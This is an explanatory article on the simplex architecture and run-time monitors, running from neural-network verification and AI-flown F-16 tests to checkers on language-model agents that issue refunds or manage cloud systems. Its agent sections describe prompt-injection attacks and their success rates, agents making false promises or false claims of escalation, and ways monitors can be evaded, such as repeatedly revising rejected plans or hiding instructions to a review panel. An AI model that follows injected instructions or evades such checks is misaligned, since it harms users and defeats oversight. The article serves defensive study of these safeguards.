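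The theorems also cover only systems in which every action passes through a single monitor. Suppose a car has one monitor for its steering and another for its accelerator. The first might permit a sharp turn and the second a high speed. Each would be safe on its own, but together they would make the car skid. Wan and colleagues note that with several monitors, what each can infer may depend on what the others do, so the risks would need to be recalculated.

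Replacing the controller can still change how the machine behaves inside its limits. A worse controller will propose more actions outside the permitted set, so the backup will take over more often. A car that used to brake sharply once a month might then do so every day.

The theorems also don't protect against harms that nobody wrote into the rule. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract for an agent that books a three-night trip. The contract limits the total cost, requires well-rated hotels and allows the agent to send the traveller's passport only to the consulate, but it does not require the traveller to stay in the same hotel all three nights. A company could replace an agent that always booked one hotel with an agent that books a different one each night, and the guarantee would hold for both.

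## Applying the method to learned policies

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network, that developers have trained from data or by trial and error. The simplex argument applies to a network as well as it does to any other primary controller, but a network is much harder to assess than ordinary control software. An engineer can read the formula for the car's speed limit, √(2 × 6 × *d*), and work out what it allows at 30 metres or at 300. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that researchers use as a test case each contain about 13,000 numbers, and no single number represents a turn or another aircraft.

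Aviation rules require developers to show that software does what its requirements state and nothing else. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2020) points out that engineers cannot trace anything in a network's code back to a requirement. Networks are also harder to predict on unfamiliar inputs. If a network learned to brake only from runs that began within 50 metres of a wall, those runs are weak evidence of what it will do at 80 metres, whereas the formula gives the answer directly.

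### Proving properties of the network

Engineers can sometimes prove that a network has a certain property without understanding how the network works. Many networks consist of simple units, called neurons, that add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between a positive output and zero, the whole network follows a linear formula, which a computer can check easily. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of positive and zero outputs, each with its own linear formula.

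Verification programs avoid most of these cases by calculating bounds. For example, a tiny network might have one input *x* between −1 and 1 and two neurons that output max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). The network adds the two outputs, and an engineer wants to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron outputs at most 1, which only shows that the sum is at most 2, so the program splits the problem in two. If *x* is positive, the second neuron outputs zero. Otherwise, the first neuron does. The sum is therefore at most 1 in both cases, which proves the property for every possible input. Testing inputs one at a time could not prove this, because there are infinitely many of them.

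Reluplex, published in 2017, was the first logic-based solver designed for deep neural networks. Its developers used it to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. One such property might be that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) notes that the computation grows exponentially with the size of the network, which limited Reluplex to small networks and restricted ranges of inputs.

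Verification programs have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 programs handled 3,618 queries about 553 networks. The set includes 186 queries about ACAS Xu networks with 300 neurons each. Some of the original runs on these networks took days or never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 queries, with a limit of less than two minutes per query, and found that 139 properties held and 47 did not. For each failure, the program had to supply an input that breaks the property, which gives engineers a specific case to examine.

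The largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network. The winning program proved all 18 properties set for this classifier. However, each property covered only small changes to a single picture, affecting anything from one pixel to all of them. Such *local robustness* means that very similar pictures get the same label, but the label may be wrong, and larger changes to the picture may change it.

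Smaller networks can do worse. The competition included 45 robustness queries about three traffic-sign classifiers, each with fewer than 2 million parameters. No program proved robustness for any of the queries, and the winning program found counterexamples to 36. Two of the classifiers recognise over 95 per cent of German test signs, so they are predictable in the statistical sense, but a slight change to a picture can make them misread it.

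Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One classifier in the competition labelled 83.5 per cent of its test pictures correctly. For 66 per cent of the pictures, a verification program could prove that the label would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. When the developers trained the same type of network to withstand changes of 8 steps, the two figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent.

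The verification programs have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues penalised one program for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and another for 58. The winner had one such answer. The runner-up had none, although its developers had produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no equally simple way to check a report that a property holds. In the longer term, they want programs to supply proofs that other software can verify.

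### From the network to the aircraft

Bounding where an aircraft will go takes more than a proof about its network's advice, because a series of turns that each look reasonable can still lead to a collision. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) therefore combines bounds on the network's output with a reachability calculation of every way an encounter could develop. This proved that networks modelled on ACAS X, whether they gave horizontal or vertical advice, were safe if the aircraft moved within assumed limits. With looser limits, the calculation found encounters that might be unsafe.

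The results of the 2026 competition also depend on a model of the machine. In eighty queries, programs had to determine whether a learned controller would keep a quadrotor stable, and they proved 68 and refuted 12. But the designers of this test had replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. The proofs apply to that approximation, so an engineer would still have to show that a real quadrotor moves the same way.

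Engineers who have a complete specification can check the network against all of it. ACAS X has such a specification: a table that lists the advice for each situation. Even a heavily reduced table for drones takes up more than 2 gigabytes, but a current flight computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory. Christensen and colleagues trained networks to imitate the tables of two simplified systems, tested them on every entry, and stored the entries they got wrong in a smaller table. The software checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if the entry isn't there. The best networks gave the right advice for at least 97 per cent of entries, and with the smaller table the system matched the original on all of them.

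Real encounters fall between the table's entries, and this check does not verify the network's advice there. An earlier version of the method divided the situations into 304,000 boxes and verified the advice throughout each box, but only with both aircraft at fixed speeds. Both versions also need a table for the network to imitate. No such table exists for recognising pedestrians, because nobody can write down the right answer for every possible picture, which is why developers train a network to do it.

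### Blocking unsafe actions during training

Developers who train a policy by trial and error usually do so in simulation, because an untrained robot arm could damage itself or hit somebody. *Shielding* makes trial and error safer by preventing unsafe actions while the network is learning. Some shields offer the network only safe actions, while others correct any unsafe action it chooses. Developers can leave the shield in place after training.

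A shield may also hide the consequences of bad decisions. Suppose a spacecraft is approaching a dock, the network commands full thrust, and the shield slows the spacecraft instead. If the training data pair the network's command with the gentle approach that followed, the network may learn that full thrust works well.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested whether networks come to rely on shields in this way. The team trained 880 agents on three simulated tasks, using two learning algorithms, four kinds of shield and several ways of rewarding the agent. They repeated each combination with ten random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. Each trained agent then attempted its task 100 times, and the team compared results with the shield on and off.

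In the docking tasks, a spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from another and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 m/s. The shield enforced a speed limit that fell from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres, so a spacecraft could stay within this limit and still arrive slightly too fast. The table shows the success rates for one learning algorithm with a simplex shield. Some agents lost points in training whenever the shield intervened.

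| Task | Penalty for using the shield | Success with shield | Success without shield |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Balancing a pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Balancing a pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, agents trained without a penalty succeeded 92 per cent of the time with the shield and 34 per cent without it. The penalty reduced this dependence but did not remove it. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did as well without the shield as with it. Results also varied between random seeds, so agents with the same design and training method could differ in how much they needed the shield, and developers would have to test each one separately.

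Across all the experiments, agents trained without a shield but with a penalty for breaking the safety rule were consistently among the best when tested alone. Hamilton and colleagues recommend a shield with a penalty when training itself has to be safe. They also found that simplex shields worked better for training than filters, probably because they intervene only at the last moment and so let the agent try more of its own actions.

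Dependence on the shield does not weaken the guarantee as long as the shield works, and a shield can also improve the policy. *Learning When to Act*, a 2026 paper, describes controllers trained to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, disabling the shield and its penalty cut the average wait from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds and made control less accurate. But an engineer who plans to remove a shield, or has to allow for its failure, cannot take the network's good record with the shield as evidence that it will behave safely alone.

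### Leaving the network unverified

Engineers can also use run-time assurance, which limits the behavior of the whole machine and doesn't require proving anything about the network. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes this as the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term, until engineers can prove enough about neural networks. It also notes that Auto GCAS, the best-known success of run-time assurance, contains no machine learning.

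*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) assumes that no neural network is trustworthy. In its design, the network runs under Linux with the large software libraries it needs. The monitor and backup run on the same chip but under a separate operating system, which also handles the sensors and motors. A *hypervisor*, a small program that divides one computer between several operating systems, keeps the two sides apart, so malware that takes over the network's side cannot command the motors directly.

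This arrangement also deals with late commands. Software for neural networks is designed for high average speed, so a network that normally responds in time may occasionally take much longer. A pendulum can fall over while its controller is still calculating. If the network misses its deadline, the system can switch to the backup, just as it would for an unsafe command.

The team tested the design on a balancing pendulum and on a rover with a camera and a lidar. The pendulum follows known equations, so they could calculate a region of states from which the backup would recover. They considered it too difficult to write equations that covered every dangerous situation for the rover, so they limited its speed and how close it could get to obstacles. On both machines, the backup prevented failures caused by the network. The pendulum's limit deserves more confidence because it comes from a calculation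 like those for other safe sets. The rover's limit depends on its designers having chosen suitable distances and on the rover detecting the obstacles.

### Steering an aircraft by camera

Collins Aerospace applied run-time assurance to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, as part of its work on test problems from Boeing. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. Three conventional programs estimate the same distance, using GPS, edges and patterns in the camera images, and measurements of acceleration. The system uses whichever of the three it rates most accurate to predict whether the aircraft will stray too far.

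The system can then let the aircraft continue, slow it down or stop it, without needing a person's approval. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to produce a better estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

To test whether the monitors would catch a poorly trained network, the team trained one network only on morning images and used it at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and used it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe in both cases. An engineer would expect this kind of error from networks trained on such narrow data, but the monitors could intervene without identifying the cause.

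### Fighter jets flown by networks

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical test, with several safety layers, in which a neural network flies a fighter as wingman into formation with a piloted aircraft. A safety filter would correct commands that might cause a collision or take the wingman out of its permitted area. If the wingman still left a restricted range of flight conditions, it would switch off the experimental software and return to its normal controls. A safety pilot on board could also take over at any time.

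Engineers using this analysis examine four ways each command could cause harm: it comes in the wrong situation, does not come when needed, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or not long enough. They therefore look beyond broken parts to problems such as a turn away from the lead aircraft that is the right manoeuvre but could come too late. Testing could begin with a simulated lead aircraft, so that a mistake by the network would not put a second crew at risk.

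One of the aircraft considered for the test was the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified for experiments. Learned policies began flying it in late 2022. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, reported no major problems on the first flights but found some differences from the simulations. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the AI flew 21 missions before its first dogfight, and the two pilots on board never had to take control from it.

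The dogfights against a piloted F-16 began in September 2023. Edwards Air Force Base reports that safety pilots could independently disconnect the AI but did not need to during any dogfight. Fortune (2024) reported that about two dozen similar flights had followed the first by May 2024.

This record is good but short. The pilots switched between several AI agents, and DefenseScoop (2024) also reports that developers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over time, so the record covers many versions. Even if the 21 earlier missions had been independent trials of one system, a record without takeovers would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a takeover rate as high as 13 per cent.

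A safety pilot is also a weak backup when events move quickly. In the nose-to-nose encounters, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart, which left hardly any time for a person to notice and correct a mistake.

AI has since flown more varied tasks. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet while a person supervised. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights in which AI agents controlled the X-62A using data from an infrared sensor. *Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test Programs in Parallel* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the aircraft followed the AI's commands within limits set by its users in two recent test programmes.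 To judge how much of this record is due to the AI rather than the limits, an engineer would need to know how often the limits blocked a command.

A separate experiment tested the limits themselves. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, put a safety filter on the X-62A in September 2024 with a human pilot as the primary controller, and the pilot deliberately tried to break its limits. The filter blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

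*u* = (1 − *λ*)*u*ₚ + *λu*ᵦ,

where *u*ₚ is the pilot's command and *u*ᵦ the backup's. The weight *λ* is close to zero far from a limit and reaches one at the edge of the safe set. Only the backup acts there, so this design avoids the danger that a mixture of two safe commands takes the aircraft over the edge. The backup was a level turn through 180 degrees.

The team counted all 14 tests, flown over five flights, as successes. The aircraft stayed between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet, but exceeded its limit of 4 g by fractions of a g. The filter enforced the g limit only by capping the pilot's command. In the team's model, the force on the aircraft never overshoots the commanded value, but on the real aircraft it did. A network could replace the pilot with no change to the filter's rule. But it might change its commands faster than a pilot would and cause larger overshoots,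 so engineers should widen the margin or repeat the tests.

### When the monitor has the same wrong picture

Run-time assurance is harder to apply to learned perception than to learned control. If a network that controls an aircraft commands a dive, a monitor can check the command against the altimeter reading. A network that detects pedestrians issues no command to check. If it misses someone and the monitor relies on its output, the monitor will treat the road as empty and let the car drive on. The monitor has made no calculation error, but its proof that the car stays in its safe set assumes that the pedestrian is not there.

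A second detector helps only if it tends to fail at different times. Suppose the network and the second detector each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will miss one pedestrian in a million. But if darkness or glare makes the second detector miss 20 per cent of the pedestrians the network misses, both will miss one in 5,000, or 200 times as many. Synergistic Simplex, for example, reduces this risk by checking for obstacles with lidar and a simpler program.

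The Collins monitors share information in a less obvious way. The GPS monitor calculates the aircraft's position by adding up its movements, so small errors accumulate. The program that looks for the centreline in camera images can correct this position, and the acceleration monitor starts from the better of the other two estimates. A misleading line on the tarmac could therefore affect the network and, eventually, all three monitors. Engineers need to trace where each monitor gets its starting point, even though the three use separate sensors.

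Cofer asks more generally whether engineers can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They clearly can for altitude, but a monitor that has to recognise everything the network recognises may well need its own network.

It is similarly hard to prove things about perception, because nobody has a formula for all the pictures that show a runway. One set of queries in the 2026 competition replaces the camera with a neural network that generates images. This generator and a taxiing controller form one network with only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings. Programs proved for 59 of the 60 queries that the network's output stayed within a set range of a simpler formula, and disproved this for the other one. The proofs cover every picture that the generator can make from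 the permitted inputs, but they leave out scenes with a puddle or a parked lorry if the generator can't produce them.

### Physical limits and unwritten goals

A limit on altitude, speed or distance, such as a floor of 18,700 feet, applies to a learned policy just as it does to a human pilot when instruments that do not depend on the network can measure it.

Exact prediction works less well for learned policies. If a network is fixed and has no random element, an engineer with a copy and the exact sensor readings can calculate its next command, but usually no faster than by running the network. A slightly different reading may also change the command. The pilot of the opposing F-16 can't make this calculation without the copy and the readings.

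Physical limits also protect only what somebody thought to include. In simulated dogfights, the AI consistently beat human pilots, but the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. The AI's developers added structural limits before the first flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The omission was easy to correct because engineers already knew how much force an F-16 can withstand.

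Scoring rules can also leave out a goal. Hamilton and colleagues gave their pendulum agents a fixed bonus for every step and subtracted points for leaning or moving. Without the bonus, an agent could only have lost points, and it might have learned to let the pendulum fall at once to end the run and its losses. A shield that kept the pendulum upright would have blocked this particular shortcut.

Good teamwork is harder to define as a physical limit. In their plan for the neural wingman, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish firm safety constraints from "soft" ones, which are desirable but not required. The network would learn the soft constraints in training, while the filter would enforce only collision avoidance and the test area's boundary. If the network learned the soft constraints badly, the lead pilot might be unable to fly with the wingman even if it kept a safe distance and stayed inside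 the boundary.

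## Applying the method to language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling software tools, for example to refund €40 on a particular order. A separate program can inspect each request before it runs, much as a monitor checks the commands of a pilot or a neural network. This monitor usually has more time, because a car must act every tenth of a second while a refund can wait several seconds, or until a manager can review it.

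*ADMITBench* (2026), a test for language models that advise industrial plants, borrows simplex's separation between an untrusted controller and an independent check, but notes that it does not inherit simplex's formal guarantees. Those guarantees depend on the whole system around the controller, and some parts of that system work differently or are missing for a software agent.

### What plays each part

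| Part | Car approaching a wall | Agent issuing refunds |
|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | Orders, payments and past refunds |
| Model of what an action causes | Equations of motion | Descriptions of what each tool does |
| Constraint set | Distance never below zero | Refunds within the company's rules |
| Monitor | Calculates where a command would lead | Checks each tool call against the rules and records |
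| Backup | Full braking | Refuse the call or pass it to a person |

The company's database shows exactly how much the agent has refunded, so the monitor does not have to allow for sensor error. But the monitor must read the database directly, because an agent may claim that a customer has agreed to something when they have not. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that takes its facts from the database and a log of earlier events, and never treats the text that a tool returns as evidence.

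The monitor has no equations of motion for predicting what a tool will do, so developers have to describe each tool's effects, and they can get the description wrong. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) tested a tool that did more than its description stated, and their monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. Some tools have no useful description. A command line, for example, can do almost anything the computer can, so Sankar and colleagues' checker blocks general commands.

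Refusing a call is an excellent backup for a spending limit because an agent that stops issuing refunds spends nothing more, whereas a car that stops accelerating keeps moving towards the wall. Every total within the limit is therefore safe, so the safe set is the same as the constraint set.

Refusal works less well halfway through a job. Suppose an agent is replacing a password that ten services use. It has changed the password and updated four services when the monitor refuses the next step, so the other six can no longer log in. Under the simplex rule, the monitor should let the job begin only if a trusted program could finish it, or restore the old password, from any point. Some actions, such as sending an email to the wrong customer, can't be undone, so the monitor has to judge them correctly before the agent takes them.

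### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to €100 each. A monitor that checks only the size of each refund will allow 200 refunds of €100 in a day, or €20,000. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a purchasing agent limited to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. Three $90 purchases in a day obey the first limit but break the second. A better check on single purchases would not help, because each one is within its limit.

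To guarantee that the agent refunds no more than €500 a day, the monitor has to keep a running total. If *T* is the amount already refunded and *r* is the new request, it allows the refund only if

*T* + *r* ≤ 500.

After €430 of refunds, the agent can issue another €70 at most. The total starts at zero and no permitted refund can take it above €500, so it never exceeds €500. This is the same induction as for the car, and it holds whichever model the shop uses. It also holds however many times the agent retries, because the monitor's answer has no random element.

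A program that applies the formula can go wrong when several agents work at once. If ten agents all read a total of €430 and each then refunds €70, the total reaches €1,130. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this stale authorization, since each decision was correct when the monitor made it but not when the money moved. A manager's approval can go stale in the same way if other refunds use up the allowance while the request waits. One solution is to reserve the money before paying it, and another is to check the total again at the moment of payment.

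Shivakumar and colleagues' monitor deducts from the allowance before the tool runs and does not refund it if the tool fails. This wastes some of the allowance, but a failed or uncertain payment cannot cause overspending. *Token Budgets* (2026) caps what an agent spends on the language model itself in a similar way. It sets aside an upper estimate of each call's cost, so the cap holds only if the estimate is high enough and the provider does not change its prices.

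Monitors can also have bugs. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for agents, let an agent transfer a negative amount of its budget to another agent, which increased the first agent's allowance. With the same bug, the refund monitor would accept a refund of −€400 and reduce its total from €430 to €30.

The shop also has to define "a day". If the total resets at midnight, the agent can refund €500 at 23:59 and another €500 two minutes later. A limit on any 24-hour period prevents this.

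With a correct monitor, the shop knows that the agent can refund at most €182,500 in a 365-day year, even if every refund is a mistake. The monitor does not ensure that refunds go to people who deserve them. Five people with invented stories about broken vases could use up the day's allowance early in the morning, and the monitor would then block a refund to a customer whose vase really was broken.

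Further rules can exclude some undeserved refunds by having the monitor check that the order exists, that the customer paid for it and that the shop has not already refunded it. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a case in which a customer returns a $989.70 tablet bought with a gift card and asks for the money on a credit card. The shop's rules do not allow a refund to a different card, so the checker stops the refund and tells the agent why. None of these rules can establish what condition the tablet was in. *L3M* (2026), which proves limits on what an agent's tool calls can do, notes that an action can stay within such limits even when the agent takes it for a bad reason.

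### How well fixed rules work

Separate checks are most useful where a tool does not enforce the rules itself. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives the example of an airline tool that checks only that a booking exists before cancelling it. An agent can therefore cancel a ticket against the airline's policy without getting an error message. If the tool already enforced the policy, a second check would be redundant.

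AgentSpec, one of the earlier general systems, uses rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, a condition to check and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, the software might check whether the recipient is a family member and ask the user to confirm if not. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds, such as posting sensitive files online. Their rules stopped over 90 per cent of the unsafe programs the agent tried to run. Checking a rule took about three milliseconds, while the agent took 25 seconds on average to do a task.

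This test favours the method because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks it covers, and a person reviewed the programs that the rules flagged. They acknowledge that new kinds of risk would need new rules.

Sankar and colleagues tested agents built on five fairly small Qwen models by having them serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company. The researchers turned part of each company's written policy into 45 rules and used a theorem prover to show that the checker applies the rules correctly.

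| | No checker | Checker that only refuses | Checker that also explains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Conversations a language-model judge flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

Without the checker, the forbidden calls occurred in 28 of about 1,390 conversations. The checker prevented all of them, but agents completed fewer tasks. Telling agents which rule they had broken recovered about half of the lost completions, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Agents that received only a refusal often repeated the same call.

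The judge still flagged some conversations in which the checker had approved every call. Some of these flags were mistakes by the judge, and others involved policies that the researchers had not turned into rules. In some cases, the checker had relied on a false record of the customer's consent. A separate language model produced these records from the conversation. The proof covers whether a record of consent exists, but not whether the customer consented.

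The researchers also tried correcting calls, much as a safety filter does, instead of refusing them. They replayed 252 refused calls that a different value might have fixed, and searched for a similar call that the rules allowed. The search succeeded in 88 cases, typically within two milliseconds. Most of these corrections redirected a refund to the original method of payment. The agents never received the corrected calls, so the effect on their work is unknown.

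A second rule checker, in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), blocked at least one action in 33 of 150 airline task-model pairs and 72 of 342 retail ones. Agents still completed their tasks about as often in these cases. Together, the tests suggest that fixed rules need not prevent much useful work when agents can correct a rejected call, though all the tests used simulated customers.

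Loosening an agent's rules can unexpectedly block a legitimate job and allow a forbidden one. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the monitor uses the first permission on its list that fits. Shivakumar and colleagues show that if a developer extends the first permission to cover either file, an agent that deletes A first uses up this permission and can no longer delete B. It can also now delete A twice. The researchers' software compares old and new rules to find such problems. In 51 test edits, it approved all 21 that kept every existing job possible and none of the 30 that did not.

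### Limiting what untrusted text can do

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into text that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will follow them. A monitor cannot stop the text from influencing the model, but it can limit the consequences. *L3M* treats every document the agent reads as untrusted. An attacker might write in a file that the agent has permission to publish code. The model may then try to publish it, but the monitor's rules stay the same.

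Shivakumar and colleagues' monitor also tracks where each piece of information came from. In their main example, an agent has to send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. The monitor accepts only an address from the company's directory and only text from which an approved program has removed the private parts. If an email contains an instruction to use a different address, the agent may copy that address into the request, but the monitor will reject the request because the address did not come from the directory.

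The developers must think of every such requirement. An earlier version of the rules checked only that the text was public, so the agent could have sent Alice an unrelated public document. An attacker who can change the directory can still redirect the report.

Other designs keep instructions and data apart from the start. In CaMeL, which Shivakumar and colleagues compare with their own system, outside text can supply a value, such as a date, but should not change which steps the agent takes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a similar separation, enforced by a small trusted program outside the language model.

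Sankar and colleagues tested their checker against two kinds of attack. Without the checker, attacks that directly gave the agent harmful instructions succeeded 57.9 per cent of the time, and attacks hidden in other text succeeded 22.3 per cent. With it, the rates fell to 5.9 and 3.8 per cent. But the agents in these tests had permission only to read data, so they also failed at most legitimate tasks that required a change. Their success rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. On the telephone company's tasks, which rarely required changes, the agents did as well as they had without the checker, and the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent.

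How much a monitor reduces successful attacks also depends on the model. Shivakumar and colleagues tried to make agents send the full private report. Without a monitor, an agent using a Qwen model sent it in 15 of 20 attempts, and one using a Hermes model sent it once. With a monitor, neither sent it. In a separate test with Claude models, all 18 attacks failed even without a monitor, so the monitor made no measurable difference. The monitor would still matter to someone who needs a bound, because those failures don't rule out that another attack would succeed.

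### Promises and judgements

A monitor that checks only tool calls does not check what the agent tells people. In the customer-service and travel tests, Sankar and colleagues found that attacks aimed at the agent's written reply succeeded 30.2 per cent of the time with their checker and 41.0 per cent without it. Some attacks on medical agents also worked through the reply alone, for example by getting the agent to ignore a patient's allergies.

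The same gap affects refunds. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which a customer demands a refund far larger than the agent may offer. The agent fails if it promises the refund or falsely claims to have passed the request to the finance department. An agent could promise €100 to each of 200 customers without changing the monitor's running total. The shop could also route the agent's replies through the monitor, but the monitor would then need to recognise promises.

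Judgement can also enter a rule through the numbers it uses. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that requires a senior underwriter to review any application with three or more significant problems. One program finds four problems. Later programs dismiss one as a typing error in an address, one as a duplicate loss, and one as a difference in floor area too small to matter. The final check correctly applies the rule to the one remaining problem, so no senior underwriter sees the application. Each program did its job, but together they made a decision that the insurer had reserved for a person. Kurady and colleagues propose counting again from the original documents, using the policy's own definitions. This would work for the duplicate loss, but somebody would still have to define a significant difference in floor area.

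### Language models as monitors

A language model can read a conversation and judge whether a reply contains a promise, a check that is hard to write as a fixed rule. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a language model as a monitor, which reads the dialogue before the agent changes any data and can block the change and explain what is wrong. Such a monitor may catch problems that a fixed rule would miss, but it can also make the same kinds of mistake as the agent.

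*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) uses several models to check each other. The agents manage cloud computers, where a permitted command can still be disastrous. For example, an agent short of disk space might mistakenly delete a folder called "active" that holds the only usable backups. In this system, the agent must submit a plan and its evidence to a panel of two, four or seven language models, depending on how much harm the plan could do.

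The panel includes different models with different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator. The models cannot change anything or reach the internet. The system weights each vote by how reliable that model has been, and a model in a critical role can veto the plan. A trusted program carries out the plan only if it has a valid record of the panel's approval.

He and Yu tested this on 370 plans, 120 of them unsafe, and ran each one five times.

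| Monitor | Unsafe plans approved | Safe plans rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviewing its own plan | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel using a single model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A panel of different models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel approved about two of 600 unsafe proposals. Several copies of one model did no better than an agent reviewing its own work, presumably because the copies tended to make the same mistakes. In a further simulation, He and Yu made the mixed panel's errors more correlated. When the models always failed together, the share of unsafe plans approved rose from 0.1 to 8.4 per cent.

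The result for fixed rules understates how well such rules can work. The rules tested received only the request and a few labels, while the panel also received the state of the system and the agent's evidence. He and Yu decided which plans were unsafe by applying fixed tests to that fuller information, then checked the answers by hand. A program with the same information and tests could presumably have caught nearly all the unsafe plans. The 34.7 per cent therefore mostly reflects the information those particular rules lacked. Checking whether a backup is the last one left, for example, probably does not require a language model if the database records the answer.

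He and Yu prove that no plan can run without the required votes, as long as nothing bypasses the program that checks the votes. They do not claim to prove that an approved plan is safe. The 0.3 per cent is a statistical prediction for plans like those in the test, which they built from templates. It may change whenever a provider updates one of the models. It also applies to single proposals, so an agent that keeps revising a rejected plan may have a better chance of approval. Someone could also hide instructions to the panel in the evidence. Using different models makes it less likely that one attack will work on all of them, but does not rule it out.

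The panel typically took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds and cost about half a cent to eight cents per plan. That is slow compared with the milliseconds a fixed rule takes, but acceptable for a decision about deleting a backup. He and Yu recommend using fixed rules first and the panel for cases the rules miss. For the shop, that would mean leaving the €500 limit to a simple program and using language models only to judge whether each refund seems justified. Even if the models are wrong, the shop cannot lose more than €500 a day.

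### Robots that follow a language model's plan

When a language model plans a robot's actions, limits on speed and distance work as they do with any other controller. But a robot can stay within those limits and still cause damage, for example by slowly and accurately pouring a glass of water onto a laptop.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on an agent that controls a robotic arm. One rule allows the robot to pour liquid only onto things on a list, such as houseplants. This rule works only if the robot correctly identifies what is under the glass. Without rules, the agent carried out 79 per cent of the instructions in the breaking and dropping category and 69 per cent of those in the property damage category. With rules, it carried out no instructions in any of the ten dangerous categories, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

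The researchers also had a language model write the rules. When asked to prevent harmful pouring, it banned all pouring, including watering houseplants. For self-driving cars, its rules prevented violations in five of eight traffic scenarios, while the handwritten rules prevented them in all eight. One of the model's rules made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, the research agenda from October 2026, covers vehicles, drones and robots that contain foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The agenda would let these models describe a scene, suggest plans and draft rules, but not control the machine directly. It separates a model's capability from its authority, so the machine follows even a very good plan only while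 a monitor can confirm that the safety conditions hold. If a single action would break a limit, the system blocks or changes it. If something more basic is wrong, such as a sensor that has become unreliable, a simpler controller takes over.

The monitor needs a description of the world that it can reason about, such as a list of objects with their positions and relationships. A foundation model may help produce this list, but as with other learned perception, the monitor cannot account for a pedestrian who is missing from it. The agenda therefore calls for each entry to include its source, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is valid, and for the software to be able to return "unknown". As uncertainty grows, the monitor would restrict the model more. Engineers would have to choose many of the thresholds for these restrictions by testing, and the agenda acknowledges that such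 thresholds are not formal guarantees.

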